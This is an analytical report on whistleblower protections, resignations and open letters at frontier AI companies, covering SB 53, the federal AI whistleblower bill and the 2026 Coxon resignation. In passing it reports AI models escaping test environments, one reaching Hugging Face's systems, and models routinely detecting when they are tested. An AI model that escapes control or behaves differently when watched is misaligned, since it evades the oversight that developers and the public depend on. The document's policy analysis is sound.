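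Anthropic's published whistleblowing policy covers suspected breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy. According to AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025), these reports went to co-founder Jared Kaplan in December 2025. Kaplan later defended dropping the company's promise to pause. AIWI praised Anthropic for committing to monitor how well the reporting system works. But a channel for reporting broken promises becomes less useful when the company makes fewer promises, as Anthropic did in February 2026.

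Google DeepMind gave some of the most reassuring answers in a company survey for the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025). It said that its policies covered safety concerns that involved no rule violation, including loss of control, and that investigators could act without management's approval. Outsiders cannot check these answers against the internal policies. xAI said that its unpublished policy covered only violations of law. AIWI's founder, Karl Koch, told Transformer for *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* that one company sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter during its campaign for companies to publish their policies. He did not name the company.

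### Whether staff know and trust the channels

AIWI believes that many employees discover their company's reporting system too late, but it gives no figures. It has invited AI staff to take an anonymous survey, which it says Coventry University's ethics board approved. No results are publicly known. Because respondents choose to take part, even a large sample might over-represent people with a grievance. They also need not name their employer, so researchers would struggle to compare companies.

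Staff who never use these channels may agree with the company, but they may also have never heard of the channels or assume that the compliance team will side with management. Their silence is fairly good evidence of agreement only if most employees know about a safe way to object and trust it. Without good surveys, it is hard to tell whether they do.

Experience in finance gives staff at AI companies some reason for caution about reporting internally. AIWI reports that 75% of successful whistleblowers to the SEC in 2021 had first raised the matter inside their company, as had 95% of those in the retaliation cases the SEC documented. If both figures described the same 100 people, and 20 of them suffered retaliation, those 20 would include 19 of the 75 who first reported internally (25%) and one of the 25 who went straight to the SEC (4%).

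The real difference is uncertain because the two figures describe different groups. Part of it also has an innocent explanation, since an employer can't punish someone for a report it doesn't know about. Still, an employee who follows company advice and reports internally first gives up the protection of the employer not knowing.

### Dangers that break no law

Most American whistleblower laws protect people who report lawbreaking. In *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (2025), the legal researchers Bullock and Arnold imagine a company whose tests show that its new model can plan devastating cyberattacks. Under pressure from competitors, the company adds safeguards that its staff think are easy to get around, misdescribes the test results in public and releases the model. A prosecutor might find a charge after a disaster, but it is unclear whether the company has broken any law, so an employee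 who told the government beforehand might have had no protection against dismissal.

Law often lags behind technology in this way. Bullock and Arnold compare AI with the file-sharing service Napster, which started in 1999, when nobody was sure whether it was legal. By the time courts ruled against it, newer services worked differently enough to need separate rulings, which came only in 2005.

Sayidali and colleagues give the example of an OpenAI model that broke out of its test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation in 2026 and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It is unclear whether any law would have protected an employee who had foreseen this and warned a government agency.

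Federal employees may already report a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety even if nobody has broken the law, and railway workers may report hazardous conditions. Sayidali and colleagues say New York is the only state with a similar rule for private companies, but the Institute for Law & AI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025) discusses one in Illinois. Most frontier AI staff work in California, whose general whistleblower law covers only reports of legal violations.

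### California's SB 53

California partly closed this gap with SB 53, which took effect on January 1, 2026. It applies to "frontier developers", companies that have begun training at least one model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year count as "large" and have extra duties. In January 2026, only OpenAI and xAI were publicly known to have passed the computing threshold, and only OpenAI was known to be large, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for staff at AI companies, treats Google and Anthropic as covered too. Outsiders often have to guess which companies are covered, because companies rarely publish how much computing they use.

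An employee's rights depend on their job:

| | Staff responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents | Other employees |
|---|---|---|
| What they may report | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or any breach of the law | Any breach of the law, including SB 53 |
| To whom | The state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague in the first group who can investigate or fix the problem | A government agency, a manager, or a colleague who can investigate or fix the problem |
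| Anonymous internal channel at large developers | Guaranteed | Probably available for breaches of the law |

The first group might include only a safety team, or everyone who works on information security. Courts may have to decide. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed the group. OpenAI has apparently chosen a broad reading, since its policy lets anyone at the company use its anonymous line.

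SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of the following:

- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
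- escape the control of its developer or user.

A cyberattack that a person directs with a model's help doesn't qualify, however much damage it does. A model that harmed hundreds of people in separate incidents wouldn't qualify either. Gantt's example is chatbots that make users emotionally dependent and contribute to psychotic episodes. A researcher who must first estimate whether a new danger could harm 51 people or only 49 may decide to say nothing.

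The right to report breaches of SB 53 may prove more useful. Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it, and they may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. If a company skips a test that its framework requires, it breaks the law, so any of its California employees may report it. In Bullock and Arnold's example, an employee could now report the misleading public statements without having to prove that the model was dangerous.

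A watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 when it released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026. OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that it was confident it had complied.

Large developers must send anonymous reporters a monthly update on the investigation, and must summarise reports every quarter for officers and directors, except any accused of wrongdoing. This is an important change from 2024, when Aschenbrenner had to approach directors himself. Good faith is enough to use the channel, but the protection against retaliation applies only to people who also had reasonable cause for their belief.

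A covered employee who suffers retaliation can sue for damages and legal fees, and can ask a court to stop the retaliation while the case continues. If the employee shows that the report contributed to the punishment, the company must prove that it would have acted the same way anyway. The state can also fine the company up to $10,000 for retaliating, which is about ten minutes of revenue for a company that takes in $500 million a year. The same company could be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own safety framework.

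A report may achieve nothing even when the law fully protects the person who makes it. The Institute for Law & AI points out that the attorney general has no clear power to intervene when nobody has broken the law. Companies report their own incidents to California's emergency services office, which also has no clear power to make them change what they are doing.

### The federal bill

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would protect more people and cover more kinds of report. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the Senate version, S. 1792, on May 15, 2025 with two other Republicans and three Democrats, and the Senate sent it to its health and labour committee (U.S. Congress' *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025)). The House version is H.R. 3460.

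The bill would cover current and former employees and independent contractors at companies of any size. They could report a violation of federal law connected with AI, a failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security, or a security weakness that might let someone steal the technology. Aschenbrenner's memo was about this kind of weakness. The bill would protect reports to a manager, a colleague with authority to investigate, a regulator, the attorney general or Congress, but not disclosures to journalists.

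Under the proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act, people who suffered retaliation would complain to the Labor Department and could later go to federal court. They could get their job back, damages, and twice their lost pay with interest. No contract could take these rights away, and a company could not force the dispute into private arbitration. Luskin notes in *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* that the bill offers no reward like those the SEC pays. She also wants it to cover breaches of a company's internal safety rules.

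The bill has made little visible progress on its own. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. By early December, neither version appeared to have become law.

A separate House draft, the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), also has a section on whistleblowers, but it would override state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Whistleblower groups had already rejected such a trade in a letter to Congress, Transparency International U.S.'s *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws* (2025), which Kokotajlo also signed. They argued that it would leave staff with "the right to report violations of laws that no longer exist".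 A federal rule on dangers could make up for part of that loss, but it would not replace SB 53's ban on misleading safety statements, which are much easier for staff to prove than dangers.

In July 2026 AIWI and another research group proposed a set of amendments, which Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, explain. These are the most important:

- **Danger.** Delete the words about a failure to respond appropriately. Otherwise the employee must prove both the danger and the inadequacy of the response, and the company can point to almost any response in its defence.
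- **People.** Cover anyone whom a company has given access to a non-public AI system under a written agreement.
- **State law.** Protect reports that a company has broken a state's AI law.
- **Timing.** Presume that any punishment within 90 days of a report is retaliation, unless the company shows otherwise.
- **Visas.** Protect foreign staff whose right to stay in the country depends on their employer.
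- **Penalties.** Fine companies up to 1% of worldwide revenue, and make deliberate retaliation a crime.
- **Publicity.** Protect public disclosure if official channels have failed or would be futile, or if the danger is serious and imminent.

They also want double back pay to explicitly include equity, because courts have disagreed about whether unvested shares count. If Ruth's employer fired her for a protected report and she won her case two years later, she would have lost $600,000 in salary and $1 million in unvested shares. Courts normally subtract what a person earns elsewhere in the meantime, so her award would also depend on whether she had found another job.

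| | No new job | New job at the same salary, without shares |
|---|---|---|
| What Ruth lost | $1,600,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Double back pay without equity | $1,200,000 | $0 |
| Double back pay with equity | $3,200,000 | $2,000,000 |

A court might award her the shares as ordinary damages under the current text, but she couldn't count on that when deciding whether to speak. If back pay covered only salary, the bill would give the least help to someone like Ruth, who can easily find other work but would lose a fortune in shares.

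### Protection in Europe and under stock market law

The European Union's whistleblower rules have covered breaches of its AI Act since August 2026, for staff whose contracts fall under EU law. They also protect contractors, suppliers and job applicants. A person may go to the press in some circumstances, such as when an authority has failed to act in time or the danger to the public is imminent. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have also signed an EU code of practice that commits them not to retaliate against people who tell the authorities about serious risks from their models. Google DeepMind's London staff work outside the EU, but a 1998 British law protects certain reports of danger to health or safety.

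Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 gave its American staff another form of protection. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act forbids listed companies from punishing employees who report suspected fraud against shareholders, certain other kinds of fraud, or violations of SEC rules. Employees can report to a manager, a federal agency or Congress. Google's American staff have had this protection for years because its parent company is listed, but OpenAI is still private.

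The Act doesn't protect a report that a model is dangerous unless the danger is connected with one of these offences. It could protect an Anthropic researcher who reported that the company had falsely told investors it ran a safety test. But if the company had honestly described a reckless plan in its prospectus, there might be no fraud to report. An employee also has only 180 days to complain, compared with at least six years under the federal AI bill.

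A second financial law, the Dodd-Frank Act, offers rewards and double back pay, but the Supreme Court has ruled that it protects only people who have reported to the SEC. A researcher who told only a manager would have to rely on Sarbanes-Oxley. Gitau and colleagues note that the Labor Department dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 whistleblower cases under that law, many because the employee worked for a private subsidiary. Congress later changed the law to cover subsidiaries.

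### An evaluator who sees no law broken

Nadia works in San Francisco for a firm that tests AI models. A large private developer gives the firm early access to a new model. Nadia becomes convinced that it could help a terrorist make a biological weapon, and she thinks the planned safeguards are too weak. The developer has followed its published framework and described her results accurately, so she sees no breach of the law. She wants to warn the state attorney general.

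| Source of protection | Does it protect Nadia? |
|---|---|
| SB 53's rule on catastrophic risks | No. She doesn't work for the developer. |
| California's general whistleblower law | No. She isn't reporting a violation. |
| Sarbanes-Oxley | No. The developer is private, and she doesn't suspect fraud. |
| Federal AI bill, as introduced | Probably not against the developer, even if it became law. |
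| Federal AI bill, with the July amendments | Yes, if Congress passed them. |
| EU code of practice | Not for a report to California. The developer's promise might cover a report to the EU's AI Office. |
| The developer's own policy | Perhaps, but she may be unable to enforce it. |

SB 53 would protect an employee on the developer's safety team who sent the attorney general the same warning. Nadia may know more about the danger than that employee, because testing models is her whole job.

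The developer cannot dismiss Nadia, but it can cut off her firm's access to its models. Her employer would then have a strong commercial reason to get rid of her, or to discourage her from reporting. A law that protected only her job would leave the developer free to pressure the firm this way. Gitau and colleagues therefore want the federal bill to bind any organisation that can influence a tester's work through a written contract.

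Nadia's legal position would be stronger if the developer published a misleading account of her results. That would breach SB 53, so California's general whistleblower law would probably bar her employer from punishing her for reporting it. The developer could still end its work with her employer.

### Trade secrets, false alarms and cost

The Information reports that several AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, have opposed bills that would protect whistleblowers, arguing that trade secrets could leak. Anthropic did support SB 53, however. The concern about trade secrets is reasonable, since a few pages on how a company trains its models could be worth a great deal to a competitor, and a resentful employee might steal them and claim to be acting on conscience. Bullock and Arnold reply that the federal bill protects disclosures only to officials and to certain people inside the company.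 The companies' objection is stronger against the July proposal to protect some public disclosures, although most public disclosures would not meet its conditions.

Some reports will be false alarms, because employees can misread a test, and someone who expects to be dismissed might file a weak report to gain protection. Both SB 53 and the federal bill protect only employees who reasonably believe what they report, and the company may still dismiss them for unrelated reasons if it can prove those reasons. A mistaken report to an attorney general does much less damage than a mistaken story in the press. The harder problem is that few officials can judge a technical warning about a frontier model, so they might struggle to tell a true alarm from a false one.

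Bullock and Arnold also accept that the bill probably won't protect reports of highly speculative future harm. This excludes many false alarms, but it may also exclude reports based on the fear that brought many safety researchers into the field. A researcher who thinks today's training methods will eventually produce an uncontrollable system may be unable to name a specific danger from any existing model.

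The cost of compliance looks small for a company with hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue. The federal bill would prohibit retaliation but would not require companies to run tests or delay releases. SB 53 requires more, including annual notices that employees must acknowledge, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector*.

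Much of the detailed criticism of these laws and policies comes from AIWI and its collaborators, who campaign for stronger protection. Koch helped write several of the analyses, so the agreement among them is weaker evidence than it seems.

### Whether reporting has changed a company's decision

No report made through a company hotline, to California's attorney general or under federal fraud laws is publicly known to have stopped or delayed an AI model's release. Aschenbrenner's memo had no clear effect either. OpenAI appointed a former head of the National Security Agency to its board two months after dismissing Aschenbrenner, but nobody has shown that the memo contributed to the appointment.

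The clearest changes have been to the rules about speaking up. OpenAI withdrew the worst terms of its exit contracts after press reports, and published its first reporting policy three months after the whistleblower complaint to the SEC became public. Saunders's account of OpenAI's rule on releasing "Critical" systems suggests that employees can also change policy through ordinary argument at work, at least when several object together.

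Successful internal reports may leave no public trace. If a researcher used an anonymous line to get a dangerous release postponed, neither the researcher nor the company would have much reason to announce it. AIWI has asked companies to publish how many reports they receive, how many are anonymous, what happens as a result and how often the people who make them suffer retaliation. Anthropic has informally given METR some figures on how its channel is used, but no frontier company is known to publish such figures regularly.

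## Resignations over AI risk, from Geoffrey Hinton to Jacob Coxon

When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, he objected to the race to build ever more capable AI. He did not accuse the company of breaking a law or one of its own rules, and hotlines and whistleblower laws are of little use for a complaint like his. An employee who shares it can argue with colleagues, sign a letter or leave. Several researchers have resigned publicly since 2023.

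### Four earlier departures

Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks underlies today's AI and later won him a Nobel Prize, left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about the danger. He had once thought general AI was decades away but now expected it sooner. He has put the chance of a catastrophe at 10% to 20%, according to *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026). He wrote when he left that Google had acted very responsibly. Within a month, he and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Google's work on AI did not visibly slow.

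Jan Leike, by contrast, blamed the company he was leaving. He had co-led OpenAI's team for controlling future, much more capable AI, and when he resigned in May 2024 he wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI broke up the team. Within two weeks, its board set up a safety committee that included Altman, though nobody has shown that Leike's post was the reason. Leike joined Anthropic the same month, so he still believed that a company could develop frontier AI carefully.

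In February 2026 Mrinank Sharma, who led research on safeguards at Anthropic, resigned in a letter warning that "the world is in peril" from AI and other crises. The letter described how hard it was to live by one's values, both inside and outside the company, but did not name any decision that Anthropic had got wrong. Later that month Anthropic dropped its promise to pause training unilaterally.

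In the same week that Sharma resigned, the economist Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI over advertising. She argued in a newspaper essay that people had told ChatGPT their private fears and beliefs, and that a company selling advertisements would be tempted to exploit that information. OpenAI had just begun testing advertisements and continued despite her objections. Her complaint was about how a company treats its users, and it didn't depend on AI posing a danger of catastrophe.

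### Coxon's charge against both companies

On September 8, 2026, Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic in seven posts on X. He was 27 and had spent three years, mostly at OpenAI, working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model. He was leaving the industry, according to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*.

"Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote. He wrote that staff at OpenAI "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", while staff at Anthropic understood the stakes well and were "locked in a race to get there first" because they expected no rival to be as responsible (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*). In effect, he describes indifference at OpenAI, which is close to leogao's guess about colleagues there, and reliance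 on the replacement argument at Anthropic.

Coxon knew OpenAI much better than Anthropic. He said he had been at Anthropic for four months, and *I Agree With Jacob*, by the technology blogger paddo (2026), cites a report that Coxon joined only in July. Four months is long enough to learn how colleagues talk about the race, but not to see how the company behaves over several releases.

In his other posts he accused executives of softening their language for the press while they "express fear privately". He thought no private company should start the last stage of AI development on its own authority. He also wrote that a solution might require a temporary ban on making models more capable.

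He was more guarded in an interview the next day, telling Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors but feared that it would: "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners." His charge of irresponsibility therefore rests on a prediction and on the view that taking part in such a race is irresponsible however careful a company is. That view is a moral judgement, and people with the same information can disagree about it. By "gambling with our lives" he did not mean that Anthropic had skipped safety tests.

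Coxon also told Mills that it "sometimes feels like there's maybe excessive paranoia of OpenAI, excessive paranoia of China", and that this can help to justify pushing ahead. Exaggerated fear of rivals would weaken the replacement argument, which depends on how much worse the rival would be. In the earlier example, a careful company with a 40% chance of winning removed 2 percentage points of risk, because a rival's victory would have been 5 points riskier. If fear has inflated that difference and the true figure is 2 points, the company's care removes only 0.8 points. If its presence also adds 1 point by making everyone hurry, the world would be safer without it.

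Staff who start with an exaggerated view of their rivals can reason correctly from that view and never notice a problem. Coxon's remark comes closest to an insider's description of motivated reasoning at Anthropic, but it is a hedged impression of a mood, and some fear of rivals may be justified.

He told Mills that he finally left because of the combination of pressure to win and models that were becoming harder to monitor. He called it "just a daily fact" of the work that models detect when someone is testing them. If his account is accurate, evidence he saw on the job moved him away from his employer's position, even though his pay gave him a strong incentive to agree with it.

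### Two months short of the first shares

Coxon left Anthropic after four months. He told Mills that new staff must stay for six months before any equity vests. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he said.

Nobody has published how much he gave up, and the sum depends on what one compares his departure with. Imagine a researcher with a grant of $4 million spread over four years, an eighth of which vests after six months. Leaving in the fourth month forfeits all $4 million, but most of that was pay for years of work not yet done, which anyone who changes jobs forgoes. The real cost of leaving early is the $500,000 the researcher would have received by staying two more months.

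Someone who gives up that much money probably means what he says. Giving it up also removes the suspicion that he was talking up shares he was about to own. But it doesn't show that he is right about the danger. People have given up fortunes for mistaken causes, and a researcher with sound views may stay for the money.

Coxon still had equity in OpenAI, which made the loss easier to bear and gave him an interest in a competitor. This is weak evidence of a profit motive, though. Damage to Anthropic might help OpenAI, but he attacked both companies in the same sentence, and a ban on improving models would probably lower OpenAI's value more than Anthropic's embarrassment would raise it. Kokotajlo, who expected to lose 85% of his family's wealth by refusing OpenAI's exit terms, took a much bigger risk relative to what he had.

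Mills points out that other researchers who resigned over safety, particularly from Google, did so after years of work and presumably with their shares vested. That does not make their warnings less valuable. They could have learned more in those years than Coxon did in four months, and they were free to stop working. Treating only newcomers' resignations as sincere would exclude most of the people who know how these companies work.

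In November Coxon reportedly doubted that leaving had been right. People who give up a lot in a very public decision have a strong motive to keep defending it, so his doubt is some evidence of his candour. It also makes it harder to treat resignation as the obviously honest course.

### Colleagues who agreed and stayed

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, answered Coxon's posts within a day. "Jacob is correct here," he wrote, adding that he put the chance of AI killing everyone within the next decade above 10%. He wrote that he believed Anthropic was trying its best, but that it did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to have one.

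Samuel Marks, who leads a team at Anthropic that works on overseeing AI systems, also agreed, speaking in a personal capacity. He wrote that developers had only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior", and that they kept building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. A third Anthropic researcher, Joe Benton, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that "extreme caution" was needed. paddo also counts two OpenAI safety staff who said they thought the companies should slow down.

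These replies make it hard to argue that Anthropic's safety staff have talked themselves out of their fear. Nolan compares Hubinger's figure with a 2022 survey in which the typical machine learning researcher put the chance of extinction or something similarly bad at 5%, or 10% for a loss of human control. Those answers had no ten-year limit, so Hubinger is more worried than the typical respondent was. But he chose to work on the problem, so he is one of the people most likely to be worried. Three researchers agreeing in public also doesn't show what several thousand colleagues think.

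Marks claimed more broadly that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". If he is right, that counts against the simplest theory about money, in which a financial stake leads staff to deceive themselves about the risk. Senior staff own the most shares and have the most to justify, so they should be the least concerned. It also counts against Bénabou's model, in which workers adopt their managers' denial, because the managers would not be in denial.

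The pattern has less flattering explanations. Anthropic's founders and early staff joined a small company formed out of fear of AI, while recent recruits joined one of the most valuable companies in the world, so selection alone would make the earlier group more worried. Senior people may also see more alarming results, or risk less by saying what they think. Marks was also reporting an impression, presumably formed among people he works with.

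A person can also worry about AI and still hold a flattering view of their own employer. Coxon and Hubinger seem to agree about the size of the danger and the lack of a plan. They disagree about whether a careful company should keep going, so any rationalisation would have to be about that. Hubinger's posts show no sign of it, but they don't rule it out, because he offered little argument for staying beyond his belief that the company was trying.

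Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had replied by the end of that week. paddo quotes him as telling CNN on September 13, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him." The same day, according to CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026), he said the industry had "lied" about the risks for too long and that "we need to slow down". He had just published an essay in favour of pacing development, and argued that an extra year or two for alignment research could "greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong" (PBS News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to give safety measures time* (2026)).

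Coxon, however, suggested a temporary ban on improving models and thought a private company had no right to make the decision, whereas Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". paddo reads Amodei's essay to mean that Anthropic would keep setting its own speed while outside evaluators watched, and concludes that agreeing with Coxon required no sacrifice and changed nothing.

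That judgment is too harsh if the agreement makes it harder for Anthropic to oppose regulation later, and a chief executive who dismissed the warning would have been worse. But the episode resembles James Thomson's account of how governments domesticate their doubters. At Anthropic, the doubters include the head of alignment science and, by his own description, the chief executive.

### Are the warnings marketing?

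Critics of AI companies often suspect that talk of extinction is a form of advertising, because it makes the product sound powerful, which appeals to investors and customers. Coxon anticipated this objection and wrote in his posts, "This is not a marketing stunt." The timing was still open to suspicion, because Anthropic had filed confidentially for a stock market listing in June, and Nolan reported that it was hoping for a valuation of close to $2 trillion.

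Amodei had faced the charge before. CBS News reported in an earlier *60 Minutes* profile that some people in Silicon Valley say he exaggerates the risks to improve Anthropic's reputation and business. He replied that his concerns were genuine, and that people could already verify some of his claims but would have to wait to judge others. This answer is fair but limited. People can check the claim that models have broken out of test environments, and both OpenAI and Anthropic announced such incidents in the summer of 2026, but they can't check the claim that a later model might kill everyone.

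The objection combines several claims, which don't all apply to the same people. It applies least to Coxon, because he had left the company, owned none of its shares and told the public that it was behaving irresponsibly. Hubinger and Marks still worked there and may well have had shares to protect, but their statements were odd advertising. A company that wants to look powerful can say that its models are frighteningly capable, but it gains much less when its own head of alignment science adds that nobody there has a plan for controlling future models.

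Anthropic's prospectus is a better test of whether the company warns of extinction to attract investors. If such warnings helped sell shares, Anthropic would probably have featured them there, but Mowshowitz thought the company played down the risk. This isn't conclusive, because lawyers write prospectuses cautiously. The warnings could also be aimed at recruits, or at politicians who might favour a company that sounds responsible. Amodei's public statements could serve those purposes and still be sincere and true.

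Coxon became famous overnight, which some people would value more than $500,000 in shares. paddo relays evidence that he planned the publicity. The Wall Street Journal published an exclusive interview 18 minutes before his first post, and three accounts that cover AI policy shared the post within 15 minutes. The planning made the reaction less spontaneous than it looked, but it is weak evidence about his sincerity, because anyone who wanted a warning to be heard would do the same.

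### What a resignation gains and loses

Leaving gave Coxon an audience, and a freedom to speak that his former colleagues lack. In November, Stanford HAI's *Regulation, Policy, Governance* page advertised a conversation between him and the political philosopher Rob Reich, an invitation few 27-year-old engineers receive. But employees who stay can also be believed. The Next Web thought Hubinger's reply newsworthy because he still had the job, and the public learned more about the state of Anthropic's safety research from his admission that the company lacked a plan than from anything in Coxon's posts.

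How much influence a person loses by resigning depends on their work. Coxon helped make models more capable. His replacement may be just as good, so his departure may not slow that work, but it doesn't weaken Anthropic's safety research either. Leike and Sharma led safety teams, so their departures could do real damage to safety research at the companies they left. Leike limited the damage by moving to another frontier company, where he could continue similar work.

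The people who remain may also be less worried on average. In a hypothetical department of 100, 20 people put the risk of catastrophe at 30% and the other 80 put it at 5%, for an average of 10%. If half of the worried group resign and the company replaces them with people who think the risk is 5%, the average falls to 7.5%, although nobody has changed their mind. The next person who objects to a release then has about half as many likely allies. This may already have happened at OpenAI, which by leogao's account regularly loses the staff who care most about extinction. If Marks is right about seniority, it has not yet happened at the top of Anthropic.

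Hirschman expected exit to weaken voice, but Coxon's exit encouraged voice, at least for a week. Hubinger, Marks and Benton spoke up because a colleague had left, and each could do so at less risk because the others did too. No public report suggests that Anthropic punished any of them. The company gave CBS a standard statement about its safeguards and let its researchers contradict the statement's reassuring tone.

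An employee deciding whether to resign therefore has to consider how colleagues will respond. A resignation that prompts ten others to speak may achieve more than years of quiet argument, but one that removes the only sceptic from a team that approves releases could make things worse, even if many people read about it. Coxon could not have known which effect his resignation would have, and Sharma's resignation from the same company seven months earlier had prompted no comparable response from colleagues.

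### Attention and changed conduct

Coxon's first post had 169 million views by September 13, about 28 times as many as Leike's.

| Departure | Reported views of the post | Change at the company |
|---|---|---|
| Hinton, 2023 | No comparable figure; known mainly through the press | None known |
| Leike, 2024 | 6.1 million | New board safety committee, cause unclear |
| Sharma, 2026 | About 1 million in two days | None known |
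| Coxon, 2026 | 169 million in five days | None publicly tied to the post |

Views are a crude measure, since X counts a view whenever the post appears on someone's screen. About 5 in 1,000 views of Sharma's post led to a repost, compared with 1 in 1,000 for Coxon's. Sharma's post probably reached mostly people who already cared about the subject, while Coxon's spread far beyond them.

His argument was not new, as Lichtenberg points out, and more senior people had already made it. paddo thinks the confirmation from inside Anthropic made the difference, while Lichtenberg puts more weight on timing. When Hinton left, ChatGPT was five months old and the public was mostly amazed by it. By September 2026, large majorities of Americans opposed new data centres near their homes, and 77% in one poll worried that data centres would raise electricity prices, so many people were receptive to criticism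 of AI companies. Both explanations are plausible, and four cases are too few to choose between them.

Lichtenberg also mentions the "availability cascade", described by Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein, in which people find a claim more plausible because they keep hearing it. This can happen as easily with true claims as with false ones, so the size of Coxon's audience is no reason to trust him more than Sharma or Hinton.

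Politicians reacted within about two days. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, called the warning "scary as hell". In Britain a former Treasury minister called for an international treaty on superintelligence. Senator Bernie Sanders was already preparing a bill to pause AI development when Coxon posted.

Forlini (2026) complained in Fortune that Coxon had not answered the most important question, what people should do. This is a little unfair, since he had suggested a temporary ban. But he did not explain who would enforce it, how it would bind Chinese companies or what would end it, so a frightened reader had nothing specific to ask of Anthropic or OpenAI. Kokotajlo's refusal to sign OpenAI's exit contract reached far fewer people, but it helped change the company's conduct within weeks. It exposed a document that OpenAI could not defend and could withdraw without giving up much, whereas Coxon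 was asking companies to give up the race.

On the day he posted, OpenAI told reporters that it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than any it had released. Ten weeks later, Anthropic's shares began trading.

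## Open letters and anonymous warnings by current staff in 2026

Six weeks before Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, more than a thousand AI company employees signed a public statement about the speed of AI development. Many senior managers also signed, and OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it, whereas Google's protesters had opposed their managers.

### The Pacing the Frontier statement

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter published on July 28, said that the leading AI companies thought they might be close to automating AI research, after which AI could improve too fast for people to understand or control. Its signatories wanted society to have a way to gain time, but said that competition discouraged every company and country from slowing down alone. They asked only that the US government support international work on "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the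 frontier of automated AI development". Such tools might include a way for one company to check that another has slowed down, and rules about who can order a slowdown.

Stan's *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (2026) notes that the signatories wanted the option to slow down later if they needed it, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. A week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed its models' escape and the break-in at Hugging Face (ABC7, *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, 2026).

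The statement had 1,134 signatures on its first day. By August 2 it had 1,324, according to the blogger Willison. The signatories came from nearly a dozen employers, according to SmarterX, an AI education company. They included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, Jakub Pachocki and Shengjia Zhao. Dario Amodei, Jared Kaplan and other founders of Anthropic signed, as did Anca Dragan, who leads AI safety and alignment at Google. Ilya Sutskever, who had left OpenAI to run his own AI company, also signed.

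*Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a copy of the first day's list, breaks the signatures down by employer. The shares below are rough because most of the workforce figures are estimates.

| Employer | Signatures on July 28 | Workforce | Share who signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | About 5,300 in November | 10% or more |
| OpenAI | 330 | Perhaps 5,000 | About 7% |
| Google | 191 | About 190,000 | 0.1% |
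| Meta | 62 | Tens of thousands | Well below 1% |

Anthropic was growing, so its true share in July was probably above 10%. The OpenAI estimate starts from its 770 staff in November 2023 and relies on leogao's remark that the company roughly doubled in size every year. Google's share looks tiny because most of its staff do not work on AI. If all 191 had worked at Google DeepMind, which had about 4,000 people in 2024, they would have made up at most 5% of the lab.

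The share of staff who signed at Anthropic was about twice the share at Google who signed the letter against Project Maven, but Google's chief executive did not sign that letter. At OpenAI, 7% of staff signed, which is consistent with leogao's guess that most colleagues don't consider extinction a serious danger, although people can have many other reasons for not signing. Leo Gao of OpenAI, apparently the same person, did sign, and commented that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally".

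### A safe gesture or a sensible request

Unlike most staff who sign open letters, these signatories did not ask their employers to change anything. The companies could carry on as before while the government considered the request. Sam Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Signing at OpenAI and Anthropic therefore meant publicly agreeing with the company, which is hard to call dissent.

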